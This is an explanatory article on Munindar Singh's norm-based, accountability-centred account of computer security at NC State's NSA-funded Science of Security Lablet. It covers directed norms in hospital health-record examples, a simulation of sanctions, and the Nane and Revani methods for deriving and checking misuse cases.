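# Munindar P. Singh on norms, accountability and security in NC State's Science of Security Lablet

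## The Lablet, its researchers and their definition of a norm

Munindar P. Singh is a computer scientist at North Carolina State University (NC State) who studies how independent people and organizations can work together through software. Singh helped lead the university's Science of Security Lablet, a small research group that did unclassified work and was funded by the US National Security Agency (NSA) for about a decade. There, with Özgür Kafalı, Laurie Williams and others, Singh developed an account of computer security that starts from what the people around a machine may expect of one another, and who has to answer when someone breaks such an expectation. Its basic unit is the norm, a conditional expectation that one party may hold of another, and that people can and do violate. Most of the examples come from hospitals, which have to keep patients' records private while letting many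 staff read them.

### The program and its funding

Official pages disagree about when the wider Science of Security program began. The Science of Security Virtual Organization's *Science of Security Virtual Institutes*, on the program's public website, gives 2008, while NSA (2018) gives 2012. In October 2011 the Information Trust Institute's *Science of Security "Lablet" Established at the University of Illinois* (2011) announced Lablet grants to three universities: Illinois, Carnegie Mellon and NC State. The NSA approved their first research proposals that December, according to the Science of Security Virtual Organization's *NSA Science of Security Lablet Activities*, and the first quarterly meeting took place at NC State on January 25, 2012. The Illinois announcement put the initial grant at $1 million per university, while NC State and later accounts put it at $2.5 million, so the smaller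 figure was probably a first instalment.

A second round followed in 2014, when the University of Maryland joined. Nextgov's *NSA funds 'science of cybersecurity' research* (2014) reported that each of the four universities received between $1 million and $2.5 million for the first year, about $8.2 million in all, and that the government could extend the work for two more years. In March 2018 the NSA awarded five-year contracts to six Lablets, again including NC State's. NC State's *Research Grants* page lists that award at $2,190,895, from April 2018 to September 2022, with Williams and Singh as principal investigators.

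The Lablet's end date is less clear. NC State dates its last set of projects to 2018–2023, and NSA (2024) says that "Virtual Institutes" replaced the Lablets in 2024. The institutes group projects by topic, and the agency can add or retire projects within them. None of the eleven projects that the Science of Security Virtual Organization lists under the institutes is at NC State.

The NSA's *National Security Agency Announces the Creation of New "Lablets"* (2014) lists five "hard problems" that the agency was funding the Lablets to work on. Four were how to build large secure systems out of parts whose security properties are known, how to measure security, how to keep a system running after an attacker has taken over some of it, and how to model the behavior of users and adversaries. Singh's work belonged mainly to the fifth, "policy-governed secure collaboration", which NC State describes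 as the search for ways to express and enforce rules about data when the users answer to different authorities and need the data for different things.

Williams, a software security researcher, led the NC State group from the beginning, at first with Michael Rappa, the director of the university's Institute for Advanced Analytics. In the second round, Singh worked on two projects about norms, described in NC State's *SoS Lablet Annual Report*. One built a formal language for stating and checking security norms. The other ran simulations of research organizations that police themselves by norms of productivity and security, and had people play games based on the same models. In the third round, Singh led a $1.29 million project on accidental and malicious misuse, with Williams and William Enck. Kafalı, then in the same department, was first author of the two papers that matter most here. *NANE*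 (Kafalı, Singh and Williams, 2016) sets out a method for finding misuse cases. *How Good is a Security Policy against Real Breaches*, written a year later by Kafalı, Jones and colleagues, compares the US health privacy law with reported breaches.

### What "science of security" meant

Williams used encryption to explain the idea. A cipher rests on mathematics that gives a predictable level of protection. When NC State announced the Lablet, Williams said that for other ways of preventing or detecting attacks, the science "is either rudimentary or does not exist." In *The Science of Security*, a set of lecture slides from 2014, Singh more bluntly described the usual practice as finding a bug, patching it and then finding another. Singh wanted theoretical principles grounded in evidence, with repeatable experiments and falsifiable hypotheses.

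A team in one Lablet project reviewed the research on intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, and found no consistent way of measuring success. Among the sampled papers that reported precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks), fewer than half also reported recall (the share of real attacks that set off an alarm). A detector that raises one correct alarm in a year has perfect precision, however many attacks it misses. According to NC State's summary, researchers often chose the measure that made their own system look best. This practice had not improved as the number of papers grew.

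Some researchers doubted that the new label would help. Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little agreement on what "scientific" meant in security research, and little use of practices that are standard in other sciences. They complained that researchers treat proofs about a mathematical model as if they were facts about deployed systems. They also pointed out that many security claims are impossible to refute. Refuting the claim that a system must have some feature to be secure, for example, would require finding a secure system without it, but nobody can observe that a system is secure, only that nobody has broken it yet. Jonathan Spring, Tyler Moore and David Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, replied to the broader charge that security cannot be a science. They argued that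 such complaints rest on an outdated picture of science as universal laws and controlled experiments. Biologists and others, they noted, also explain things by mechanisms and learn from structured observation, and security researchers already do the same. This seems right, but it answers those who say security cannot be a science better than it answers Herley and van Oorschot, whose main complaint was about how researchers behave.

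Singh's definitions of a system and a norm are stipulations, so no experiment could refute them. Their usefulness depends on what people manage to do with them.

### A system as a small society

Singh counts the people who use a computer system as parts of it, though they are ordinarily seen as standing outside the hardware and software. Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013) defined a sociotechnical system as a "multistakeholder cyber-physical system", meaning computers and physical equipment in which several independent parties have a stake. An extended abstract of that paper from two years later described such a system more simply as a "microsociety" in which autonomous parties interact with and about technical objects. Singh (2024) still uses the definition in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, a set of course slides.

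The 2013 paper's example was the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project through which scientists, teachers and members of the public share buoys, underwater gliders and data. Because the initiative would not own most of the equipment, no central manager could give everyone orders. Its designers also expected nearly all of its original technology to be obsolete before the project ended, so no particular piece of software could serve as the lasting standard of correct behavior. Singh proposed using the norms among the participants as that standard.

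Autonomy, in this account, means that each party decides for itself what to do, and so may break a norm. A researcher who borrows an instrument can post its data on an outside website even if the agreement forbids it, because the initiative does not control that website. But the initiative can hear a complaint and either impose a sanction, such as a public retraction or the loss of an account, or decide that the breach was justified. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher finds a severe algae bloom beneath the surface of Chesapeake Bay and goes straight to the press, against the terms of the collaboration. The researcher is absolved in the sanctioning process because the disclosure protected public health.

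Two restrictions keep the definition from covering all of social life. Norms cover only conduct that affects other parties, and an expectation counts as a norm only if it has some contractual force, so that it matters whether people meet it.

### The form of a norm

In the security papers a norm has a type and four further parts:

`n(subject, object, antecedent, consequent)`

The subject is the party whose conduct the norm is about, and the object is the party with respect to whom the norm arises. The antecedent is the condition that makes the norm active. The consequent is the act or state that the norm then requires, permits or forbids. If the antecedent does not come true in the time allowed, the norm expires. Singh's earlier version also included the organization within which the norm arises, and it had five types of norm. Kafalı and colleagues use commitments, authorizations and prohibitions,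 but not sanctions or powers. A power is the ability to change other people's norms. For example, a system administrator may have the power to create accounts and yet be prohibited from doing so without approval. An administrator who creates one without approval violates the prohibition, but the account still works.

The hospital examples involve electronic health records (EHRs), which are patients' charts in digital form, and protected health information (PHI), which is health information that can identify the person it concerns. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the US law whose rules govern the privacy and security of both. These rules at first bound only "covered entities", meaning health plans, clearinghouses and care providers who do business electronically. Later rules extended them to the "business associates" that handle such information, and these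 associates can now face civil and criminal liability for a breach (Brookings, 2017).

Here is a commitment from the 2016 paper:

`C(PHYSICIAN, HOSPITAL, access_EHR(PHYSICIAN, PATIENT), logout(PHYSICIAN, one hour))`

The commitment becomes active when a physician opens a patient's record. The physician is then accountable to the hospital for logging out within an hour, and violates the commitment by staying logged in longer. For example, a physician who opens a chart at 1:45 to prepare for a two o'clock visit and logs out at five has broken the commitment, even though there was nothing wrong with reading the chart.

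A prohibition has the same direction of accountability:

`P(PHYSICIAN, HOSPITAL, ¬consent(PHYSICIAN, PATIENT) ∧ ¬emergency, access_EHR(PHYSICIAN, PATIENT))`

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the prohibition is active whenever the patient has not consented and there is no emergency. A physician who opens the record under those conditions violates the prohibition and is again accountable to the hospital.

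With an authorization, the accountability runs the other way:

`A(PHYSICIAN, HOSPITAL, treat(PHYSICIAN, PATIENT), access_EHR(PHYSICIAN, PATIENT))`

This authorization becomes active when the physician is treating the patient. The physician may then open the record but has no duty to. The hospital does have a duty, because it granted the access. Under this rule, the object of an authorization is accountable to its subject, so if the hospital's software blocks a treating physician from opening the record, the hospital is at fault. Denying access can therefore be a violation, although people who design access controls tend to think of it as the safe answer.

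Kafalı and colleagues count an authorization as violated when its antecedent holds and its consequent does not. Taken literally, this means the hospital violates the authorization whenever a treating physician has no reason to look at the record and so never opens it, which cannot be the intention. The sensible reading is that the hospital violates the authorization when the physician tries to open the record and the hospital prevents it. Anyone checking the logs for violations would then need to see failed attempts as well as successful ones.

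The rule also differs from the earlier one, although Kafalı and colleagues present their view of authorizations as agreeing with Singh's established model. In 2013 Singh held that a party violates an authorization by acting when the condition is false. Suppose an instrument's owner authorizes a colleague to use it between seven and nine in the evening. Under the 2013 rule, the colleague violates the authorization by using the instrument at ten, but a lockout at eight would not count as a violation. Both papers describe an authorization as a privilege for its subject and a liability for its object, and the 2016 rule fits that description better. Unauthorized use then falls under a separate prohibition, which seems the natural place for it.

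Kafalı and colleagues use the verbs in legal text to translate it into norms. "Must" becomes a commitment, "may" an authorization, and "must not" a prohibition. An analyst does this by hand and can easily make mistakes. One of their examples is the HIPAA rule that a covered entity may not disclose protected health information unless the patient authorizes it in writing. Their printed formal version has the patient's consent as the antecedent instead of the absence of consent, so read literally, it forbids disclosure exactly when the patient has agreed to it.

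This account differs from ordinary deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission. Its basic operator applies to a state of affairs, so O(p) means that it ought to be the case that p. If p is "the session is closed" and the session stays open, we can infer that something is not as it should be, but not whose job it was to close the session or who may complain. The problem is worse for permission. Standard deontic logic defines "p is permitted" as "it is not obligatory that not-p", and nobody can violate the mere absence of an obligation, so the logic could not express the locked-out physician's grievance. For this sort of reason, Singh treated norms as relationships between particular parties rather than as "amorphous properties" of a system. Kafalı, Singh and Williams later wrote in *Toward Normative Threat Models to Prevent Misuse* that a norm "captures who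 is accountable to whom and for what."

The idea of a directed norm is older than Singh's work. A century earlier, the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, whom Singh cites on powers, had analyzed legal rights as relations between two parties. In the 1990s, Henning Herrestad and Christen Krogh added a bearer and a counterparty to the obligations of deontic logic. Singh's more distinctive step was to use a norm's direction to determine who is at fault when security fails.

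Because norms are directed, whoever writes one must also choose its object. In all three hospital examples the object is the hospital, so only the hospital has standing, under the norm as written, to call a physician to account for opening a patient's record without consent. To give the patient that standing, the analyst has to write a second norm with the patient as its object.

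## Why Singh calls security a sociotechnical problem of accountability

Singh thinks that deciding who may complain about a breach is part of security, not just a legal matter for afterwards. Singh (2015) made this case in *Cybersecurity as an Application Domain for Multiagent Systems*, addressing researchers who study how independent parties, human or software, interact.

### The argument of the 2015 paper

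Singh starts from the premise that security is a problem mainly because the parties around a system have conflicting interests, so nobody can reduce it to the problem of a single decision-maker. Adversaries are not a special kind of party, since a company may guard its own secrets while it spies on a competitor.

The next premise is that security concerns open systems, in which nobody knows all the participants and their actions in advance. If designers could draw a perfect boundary around a system, they would only have to make it work correctly. Every successful attack breaks an assumption about how others will behave. Singh extends this to ordinary users whose unexpected actions push a system outside the range its designers planned for.

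An attacker can therefore target three parts of a system. Attackers break into the technical architecture, for example by installing malicious software. They deceive users, perhaps by posing as one of them with a stolen identity. They also subvert what Singh calls the social architecture, which is the rules about who may join, in what role, and what members may expect of each other. In Singh's example, the members of a group vote on how to share resources, and some of them trade votes to skew the result, without any machine malfunctioning. An attacker can also combine these methods, by getting into a software company through deception and then planting malicious code in its product.

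Since the rules among the parties are norms, Singh identifies a security property with a norm, and a security violation with the violation of a norm. Even when investigators trace a weakness to the software, Singh says, the root cause is usually that somebody failed to respect a norm, for example by sharing a password or leaving a firewall unpatched. People fail in this way out of malice, or because the norm was stated badly or not at all.

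Singh still sees a use for technical defenses, because the social rules depend on uncorrupted machines, which in turn depend on people keeping the rules. Singh also admits that the emphasis on norms "partly reflects our taste in research."

### Is a broken norm usually the root cause?

The premises about conflicting interests and openness are hard to dispute. The claim about root causes is much stronger, and Singh offers little evidence for it. His main support is a 1994 document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which called insider attacks "the primary threat to computer systems". That document was 21 years old when Singh cited it, and it described what had "traditionally" been the case. An insider attack is also ordinarily a deliberate misuse of legitimate access, but Singh stretches the term to cover any failure to respect a norm, such as a colleague forgetting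 to install a patch. A statement about disloyal insiders is not evidence of how often software flaws begin with such a lapse.

The claim may also be true only by definition. Suppose a programmer makes a small error that lets an attacker take over a machine. If the programmer skipped a review that the employer required, a norm was broken. But if everyone followed the procedures and still missed the error, we can find a violation only by supposing a further norm, that code must contain no such errors. An analyst who adds such norms after the fact will find a broken one behind every failure.

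Singh makes this easier by counting violations of unstated norms. That fits badly with his work with Amit Chopra, a computer scientist at Lancaster University. In their account, an expectation becomes binding only when an organization recognizes it as legitimate. A group may have a habit that the last person out of a room turns off the lights, but nobody has to answer for leaving them on until the group declares the habit a rule.

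One of Chopra and Singh's own examples suggests a limit to explaining failures by broken norms. In *The Thing Itself Speaks* (2014), they discussed the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. They noted that investigators had not found any firm in breach of the rules and had pointed instead to a complex pattern of trading. US prosecutors later charged one trader with manipulation, but a system of people and machines can still fail badly while everyone in it keeps the norms. Asking who broke which norm is useful after a failure, but the question will not always have an answer.

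### Who may call whom to account

In *Accountability as a Foundation for Requirements in Sociotechnical Systems* (2021), Chopra and Singh define accountability as one party's standing to call on another to explain its actions. They take the idea from political theory and medical ethics. If a hospital leaks a patient's records, the patient has standing to demand an explanation and possibly a remedy, because the patient could legitimately expect the hospital to keep the records private.

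In a 2021 talk, *Socially Intelligent Infrastructure*, Singh used an example to show why it matters who owes what. Suppose X has to arrive before Y. If this is only a general constraint on the system, nobody has to answer for a failure. If X has committed to a third party, Z, then X has to answer to Z and may choose to come early. If Y has made the commitment, Y may choose to come late. If a fourth person, W, has made it, W has to persuade X or Y. The desired outcome is the same in every case, but who has to explain a failure depends on who made the commitment.

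Only people and organizations can be accountable in this sense. In one of Chopra and Singh's hospital examples, the records software fails to tell nurses that a physician has ordered a patient's transfer. They make the operator who configures the software answerable for the failure, since it makes little sense to demand an explanation from the software. Other researchers use the word differently. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) call the notion "elusive to define" and ask what it would mean for software agents themselves to be accountable to one another.

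Computer scientists have often treated accountability as traceability, the ability to tell who performed an action. Chopra and Singh argue that traceability helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient. A patient can hold a hospital accountable for a leak without knowing which nurse was responsible, and a customer can hold a network provider accountable for an outage that an outside attacker caused. If Alice gets Bob to break a rule for her so that the trail leads to him, she is still accountable.

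This seems right, but the separation is less clear in practice. Chopra and Singh also hold that accountability is meaningless if the party with standing cannot observe the conduct. The patient needs to find out that somebody leaked the record, even if not which nurse did it. Patients can rarely see who opens their charts, so a norm against opening charts without consent would mean little to them unless the hospital kept logs and disclosed their contents.

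Chopra and Singh also separate accountability from punishment. They criticize Joan Feigenbaum and colleagues, who in 2011 treated accountability as the loss that a party suffers for failing to act as expected. Suppose a hospital prohibits a nurse, Bob, from giving a controlled drug without a prescription, and Bob will lose a bonus if he does. Chopra and Singh argue that a definition based on penalties turns Bob's duty into "obey or lose the bonus", so once he loses the bonus he has nothing left to explain. If the patient is flatlining and Bob knows that nobody will punish him for giving the drug, the expected penalty is zero, but someone should surely still ask him what he gave and why, and the hospital might even reward him.

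This is persuasive about what "accountability" ordinarily means. But Chopra and Singh do not weigh one advantage of a definition based on penalties, which is that it still applies to people who will never explain themselves, as long as breaking the rules has bad consequences for them.

Their account also covers sanctions, which it treats as the content of further norms. Singh (2025) gives an example about wearable health devices in the course slides *Norms and Organizations*. A health service prohibits third parties from forwarding a patient's data. In a separate norm, it commits to the patient to impose a sanction within ten days if it counts more than two violations in the year after the patient signs up. If the service ignores the violations, it breaks that commitment, and the patient can complain about the breach.

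To try out the approach, Chopra and Singh reworked a published study of patient transfers in a 501-bed hospital. The receiving departments complained that patients arrived from the emergency department poorly looked after and with lab work missing. The emergency department's charge nurse did not consider the patients' condition the department's responsibility. In 2014, Chopra and Singh proposed making the emergency department accountable to the receiving departments for a complete report. In 2021, they instead proposed making it accountable to the patient for completing the lab work, and giving employees the power to decline assignments beyond their capacity. Both proposals are sensible, but they give different people the right to complain, and the method provides no way to decide which is better. Chopra and Singh did not try either one in the hospital, and they acknowledge that no such scheme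 can force people to do what they are accountable for.

### Distant criminals and badly served users

Accountability works best among people who have a continuing relationship. Singh counts attackers as part of the system and subject to its norms. But in Chopra and Singh's account, a party normally joins an organization by taking on a role and accepting that role's requirements. A ransomware gang in another country has not accepted any role or requirements in the hospital it attacks. According to Singh's 2025 slides, an organization controls its members mainly by threatening to expel them, which has no effect on a gang that was never a member.

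Singh allows that the relevant society may be all of human society, which has criminal laws. But if the police cannot reach the gang, those laws do not hold it accountable in practice. A better reply is that other parties can still be held accountable. The hospital has to answer to its patients for how it protected their records, just as the network provider has to answer for the outage. Singh also says that deterring adversaries is a less significant use of norms than dealing with the poor decisions and social failures that let attackers in. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the theory. The theory can identify who should answer for weak security, but the hospital still needs technical means to keep the gang out.

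The opposite worry is that the theory holds some people accountable too easily. Anne Adams and Angela Sasse argued in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999) that people who are careless with passwords are often reacting to security rules that do not fit their work. An analyst who records each shared password as a user's violation of a norm may overlook the designers of a bad system.

In the 2015 tutorial *Policy-Governed Secure Collaboration*, Singh said that users subvert managers' orders when the system does not meet their needs, and that this creates vulnerabilities. Chopra and Singh distinguish holding people accountable from blaming them, since a person held accountable gets to explain. They suggest that an IT operator could be accountable for ensuring that passwords are strong enough, and doubt that it is realistic to hold users accountable for this without software to help them. An analyst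 can therefore use the theory to assign the fault to the designer, but has to write a norm that does so, and a manager who commissions the analysis may prefer norms that bind the staff.

### Preventing a violation or answering for it

In *SoK*, a set of slides from 2014, Singh describes two ways an organization can deal with conduct it does not want. Regimentation makes the conduct impossible, while regulation leaves it possible but discourages and corrects it. Singh associates regimentation with closed systems and a pessimistic view of people, and regulation with open systems and an optimistic view.

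The main argument for regulation is that people sometimes ought to break a rule. In Singh's 2015 paper, a physician shares a patient's private record with an unauthorized colleague to save the patient's life. Singh says withholding the record would itself be a security flaw, a "misguided denial of service". In conventional software verification, a machine is correct if it cannot do anything its specification rules out. Applying that standard to the physician would prevent good deviations along with bad ones. Singh would leave both possible and have people judge them afterwards. If a good deviation keeps recurring, the organization can change the norm.

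The example is convincing, but it does not show that access control has to be rigid. Singh takes the example from work on "break-glass" access control, in which software lets a user override a refusal in an emergency. He also cites a system that permits a violation if a responsible person takes on a duty to remedy it afterwards. So engineers had already built some regulation into technical controls.

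Flexibility can also reduce safety. In *A Sociotechnical Systems Perspective on the Science of Security and Privacy* (2019), Singh compared two specifications for a hospital's surgical procedures. Liveness was the share of all procedures that a specification supported, and safety was the share of those supported procedures that did not involve outside physicians. In a medical emergency, the more flexible specification raised liveness from 0.10 to 0.73 but lowered safety from 1.00 to 0.14. Under both specifications, the hospital's own physicians accounted for about a tenth of all procedures (liveness times safety), so the whole gain came from outsiders. When the server failed, the stricter specification had a perfect safety score but supported no procedures. The safety score treats any procedure involving an outside physician as unsafe, whether or not a patient would come to harm, so it measures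 exposure to risk.

Regulation is least attractive when nobody can undo the harm. A hospital can discipline an employee who posts a patient's diagnosis online, but it cannot make people forget it. Chopra and Singh concede that a perfect remedy may be impossible, and Singh's tutorial describes control over resources as "necessary but not sufficient". This suggests combining such control with regulation. For example, the hospital might block bulk downloads of records but let a physician open a single chart in an emergency and explain later.

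Chopra and Singh nevertheless wrote, in both 2014 and 2021, that technical means can enforce an authorization, while a prohibition "can be enforced only through social means". Taken literally, this is wrong, because software that refuses to open a chart without the patient's consent prevents what the hospital prohibits. Singh's 2025 slides give a similar example, in which a car insurer requires mechanics to get its approval before they order any part that costs more than $500. Software can prevent violations by disabling such orders until the insurer approves.

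Perhaps the claim is about what counts as a norm. According to the same slides, a norm "must be violable", so a rule against unapproved orders stops being a norm once software makes them impossible. Under regulation, the mechanic commits to getting approval first, but can still place an urgent order without it and justify the order afterwards. Software can also block only what passes through it, so it can keep a physician from opening a chart but not from describing its contents over the phone. People therefore have to enforce the prohibitions that access control can't.

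### A simulation of sanctions

If violations remain possible, an organization has to decide how to respond to them. *ENGMAS* (Du, Narron and colleagues, 2015), a Lablet paper Singh co-authored, simulates a university lab in which each student has a computer and divides their time between research and security tasks. Missing a security deadline violates a norm and weakens the student's computer, which eventually becomes unusable. Students who miss too many research deadlines have to leave the lab.

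An administrator called Carlos detects violations with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 100 percent. He either disconnects the violators' computers for one time step or disconnects everyone's. The researchers ran each setting 50 times, for up to 1,000 time steps, with 100, 500 and 1,000 students.

When Carlos detected nothing, every student eventually left the lab, because their neglected computers failed and they could no longer do research. The same happened at 20 percent detection with individual sanctions, but only in a small portion of the runs with group sanctions. At higher rates the labs survived. These are the averages for labs of 100 students:

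| Chance of detection | Violations, individual sanctions | Violations, group sanctions | Individual sanctions issued | Group sanctions issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4,587 | 1,795 | 1,833 | 56 |
| 60% | 3,515 | 1,956 | 2,111 | 86 |
| 80% | 2,907 | 2,172 | 2,331 | 115 |
| 100% | 2,533 | 2,369 | 2,533 | 142 |

Group sanctions led to far fewer violations when Carlos missed most of them, but had almost no advantage when he saw them all. With group sanctions, better detection led to more violations. In a companion paper, *Understanding Sanction under Variable Observability in a Secure, Collaborative Environment*, Du, Narron and colleagues (2015) predicted that group sanctions would increase compliance and that students would be more motivated to do research if Carlos observed the lab with a delay. They found support only for the first prediction.

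Du and colleagues suggest that group sanctions are efficient because Carlos issues fewer of them and need not identify the violators. But they count a group sanction as one sanction however many people it affects. In a lab of 100, the 56 group sanctions at 40 percent detection amount to about 5,600 disconnected computers, compared with 1,833 under individual sanctions.

The researchers also built much of the result into the model. They set its parameters by intuition, including one that raises a student's security compliance by 25 percent after each sanction. A group sanction gives everyone this boost at once, so compliance predictably rises faster. Du and colleagues had suggested that group sanctions might make students more vigilant and more willing to report one another, but they didn't simulate students observing or reporting one another.

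Carlos also never asks anyone for an explanation. The simulation is therefore about deterrence, which Chopra and Singh had distinguished from accountability a year earlier. Under group sanctions, a student who has completed every security task loses network access along with everyone else and has no way to complain.

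## Deriving misuse cases from violated norms

Software designers often describe what a system is for in use cases, which list the steps someone takes to get something done with it. In *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, Sindre and Opdahl defined a counterpart, the misuse case, as a completed sequence of actions that results in a loss for the organization or for someone with a stake in it. In their example of an online shop, a crook floods the system through its ordinary registration function. Because many attacks work through ordinary functions, Sindre and Opdahl advised analysts to write the use cases first and then look for ways to abuse them.

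Røstad's *An extended misuse case notation* added a symbol for insiders, such as hospital staff who use emergency access to snoop in patients' records. The symbol helps analysts record this kind of misuse, but they still have to think of each misuse themselves. Kafalı and colleagues wanted a program to derive misuse cases from norms. In their method, Nane (Turkish slang for "shenanigans"), a misuse case is an enactment that violates a norm. An enactment is one possible history of the system, given as a set of events with their times.

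### The nurse at the open session

A physician, Alice, and a nurse, Don, are looking at a patient's record on Alice's computer. Alice takes a call and leaves the room without closing her session. Don knows that Alice is treating one of his neighbors, and he uses her session to read the neighbor's record.

Hospitals commonly use role-based access control, which gives each account the permissions that go with its holder's job. In this example, the software would also block Don from opening the record of a patient he isn't treating. But the request comes from Alice's account, and Alice is treating the neighbor, so the software would allow it.

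A computer can lock itself after a few minutes or ask for the password again before it opens another chart, so Kafalı and colleagues go too far when they conclude that technical controls cannot possibly prevent such misuse. The real objection to such controls is their side effects. In *Revani*, Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh (2016) point out that a short timeout interrupts people's work, and that they may respond by storing their passwords in the browser. In Nane, Alice instead commits to the hospital that she will log out, so leaving the session open is itself a misuse for which she is accountable.

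### From a norm to its enactments

An analyst first writes the requirements as norms. For each norm, the program lists every ordering of the events the norm mentions, including histories in which some events never occur. It discards impossible histories, such as those with a patient visit before the patient's admission, and marks the remaining ones that violate the norm. The analyst then reviews the results and may revise the norm.

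Take the prohibition on opening a record without the patient's consent:

`P(PHYSICIAN, HOSPITAL, ¬consent, access_EHR)`

It mentions two events, which gives five enactments:

| Enactment | Violates the prohibition? |
|---|---|
| Nothing happens | No |
| Consent | No |
| Access | Yes |
| Consent, then access | No |
| Access, then consent | Yes |

Consent obtained afterwards does not excuse the access. Read literally, the printed algorithm classifies too many enactments as misuse, because it includes every one in which the norm does not end up satisfied. If the physician gets consent first, the prohibition never becomes active, so it expires without being satisfied, and the algorithm would classify the physician's conduct as misuse. Kafalı and colleagues treat the same conduct as compliant elsewhere in the paper, so they evidently meant to mark only violations.

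The number of enactments grows quickly with the number of events, from 16 for three events to 65 for four and 326 for five. In the hospital example, an exception for emergencies brings the number of events to three, and five of the 16 enactments are then violations. Kafalı and colleagues next add the expectation that physicians open a record in connection with a patient's visit. That makes four events, and 26 of the 65 enactments violate the revised norm if the program discards none as impossible. In all 26, the physician opened the record when there was no emergency and without first having both consent and a visit, so an analyst would learn little by reading every variant.

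Each event also occurs at most once in an enactment, so the list cannot include a case where a physician opens a record with consent and opens it again after the patient withdraws consent.

A more basic difficulty is that Nane finds only misuses that a stated norm already rules out. An analyst who has written that physicians must not open records without consent already knows the main misuse. Nane finds Alice's open session only if somebody has written a norm about logging out. Kafalı and colleagues acknowledge that a missing norm may leave a misuse unnoticed. Their program can still draw attention to cases that depend on the order of events, which people easily overlook. But Sindre and Opdahl's habit of asking who might want to do harm seems more useful for thinking of the norms.

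### Checking a log

The order of events is often not enough to identify misuse. A physician who reads a chart shortly before a visit to prepare for it would violate the revised norm, because the visit has not happened yet. Kafalı and colleagues therefore add rules about time. For example, opening a record is normal within two hours of a visit, and a visit is normal during office hours.

They write these rules in the Event Calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from a list of events. Its rules specify which events start and end a condition. For example, logging in starts the condition of being logged in, and logging out ends it. A norm's status as active, satisfied or violated is another such condition, so a program can work it out at each point in a hospital's log.

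During monitoring, Nane reports an event as a misuse if it violates a norm or if no rule marks it as normal. Kafalı and colleagues demonstrate this on an invented log of 72 hours, counted from the start of Monday, in which Nane reports three misuses by a physician called Bob. The last column of this table gives the result of applying their printed rules literally, with each logout measured from the latest access before it:

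| Hour | Event | Reported as misuse | Misuse under the printed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Bob logs in | No | No |
| 9 | Bob opens John's record | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Bob logs out | No | Yes |
| 16 | John gives consent | No | Yes |
| 32 | Bob logs in | No | No |
| 33 | Bob opens John's record | No | Yes |
| 34 | John visits Bob | No | Yes |
| 35 | Bob logs out | No | Yes |
| 56 | Bob logs in | No | No |
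| 60 | Bob opens Kate's record | Yes | Yes |
| 64 | Bob logs out | Yes | Yes |

The printed rules flag every event except the logins as abnormal. Giving consent is flagged because no rule marks it as normal. Office hours run from 9 to 17, but the log numbers hours continuously from Monday, so Tuesday's ten o'clock visit is at hour 34 and falls outside them. The access at hour 33 is then abnormal too, because there is no normal visit near it. A logout is normal only if it comes less than an hour after the physician opened a record, so both logouts are abnormal, with gaps of one hour on Monday and two on Tuesday.

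Most of these are slips that a programmer could fix in minutes. But even with the hours corrected and a gap of exactly one hour allowed, Tuesday's logout is still late and belongs on the list. The published result may be accidental, because the printed rule does not require the access to come before the logout. Tuesday's logout can therefore be measured against Wednesday's access, which gives a gap of minus 25 hours, less than the one hour allowed. Monday's logout passes in the same way, and only Wednesday's has no later access to be measured against. Whether the program did this depends on a test of inactivity that the paper does not define.

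Suppose the rules worked as intended and the hospital applied them to Don. The log would show Alice's account opening the record of the neighbor, who is Alice's patient. If the neighbor had given consent and had an appointment around that time, and Alice came back and logged out within the hour, Nane would report nothing. If the neighbor had no appointment, Nane would report an improper access but attribute it to Alice.

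The monitoring can therefore detect Alice's lapse, but it cannot identify Don. The hospital can still ask Alice to explain, and she may remember who was in the room, but investigators would have to treat the name on the account as a lead, not proof. Barth, Mitchell and colleagues (2007) were more careful on this point, and designed audit methods that use inexact information to identify a set of people who might be culpable.

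To identify Don, the hospital might need a log of who entered the room, but an analyst would not learn this from Nane's norms. Kafalı and colleagues complain that existing logs miss events that investigators need and record others that they don't, which creates a risk of its own. In a companion abstract, *Toward a Normative Approach for Forensicability*, Kafalı, Singh and Williams (2016) proposed deciding what to log by starting from what an attacker wants. Standards for logs still rarely prescribe what information to record, only its format, according to *When is logging sufficient* (2025).

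Chopra and Singh's *Custard*, from the same year, is closer to something a hospital could run. It translates norms into queries for ordinary databases, including norms with deadlines and norms that depend on how often someone has broken another norm. But Chopra and Singh assume that access software always lets authorized people in, so they treat authorizations as impossible to violate. Custard would therefore never report that the software had wrongly locked out a treating physician.

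### Repairing a specification

Nane looks for violations of the norms it is given. Revani is a method for checking whether those norms, together with the software, are enough to meet the requirements. In traditional requirements engineering, designers try to show that the software's mechanisms guarantee the requirements under certain assumptions about the environment. Kafalı and colleagues add norms to the formula:

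`Assumptions, Mechanisms, Norms ⊢ Requirements`

The symbol ⊢ means "entail". A requirement may now depend partly on what people do.

To test a specification, Revani uses model checking, in which a program examines a branching tree of possible histories. One requirement is that physicians log out after opening a record:

`AG(EHR → AF ¬LOGGED_IN)`

This means that on every branch, whenever a physician opens a record, the physician eventually logs out. The requirement fails if the program finds a branch where a physician opens a record and never logs out afterward. The analyst can run the test assuming everyone keeps the norms to find out whether the norms are sufficient. Running it again with violations allowed shows which requirements depend on a particular person's compliance.

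The main example, a hospital in a national disaster, has four requirements: nobody may disclose patients' health information, physicians must be able to open records, they must log out afterwards, and in a disaster they must be allowed to share information with a patient's family. The first specification reflects emergency medicine before a 2003 revision of HIPAA's privacy rule, and according to Kafalı and colleagues it meets only the ban on disclosure.

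Their tool repairs it with patterns, which are standard ways of changing a norm. It first replaces the authorization to open records with a stronger one, which applies in more circumstances or permits more, so that physicians can also reach a record through the emergency department's computer. Because physicians might then leave sessions open, the tool adds a commitment to log out after reviewing the record. Finally, it replaces two prohibitions on disclosure with a weaker one that forbids only disclosure to outsiders, so physicians can talk to the family. The result meets all four requirements as long as people keep the norms.

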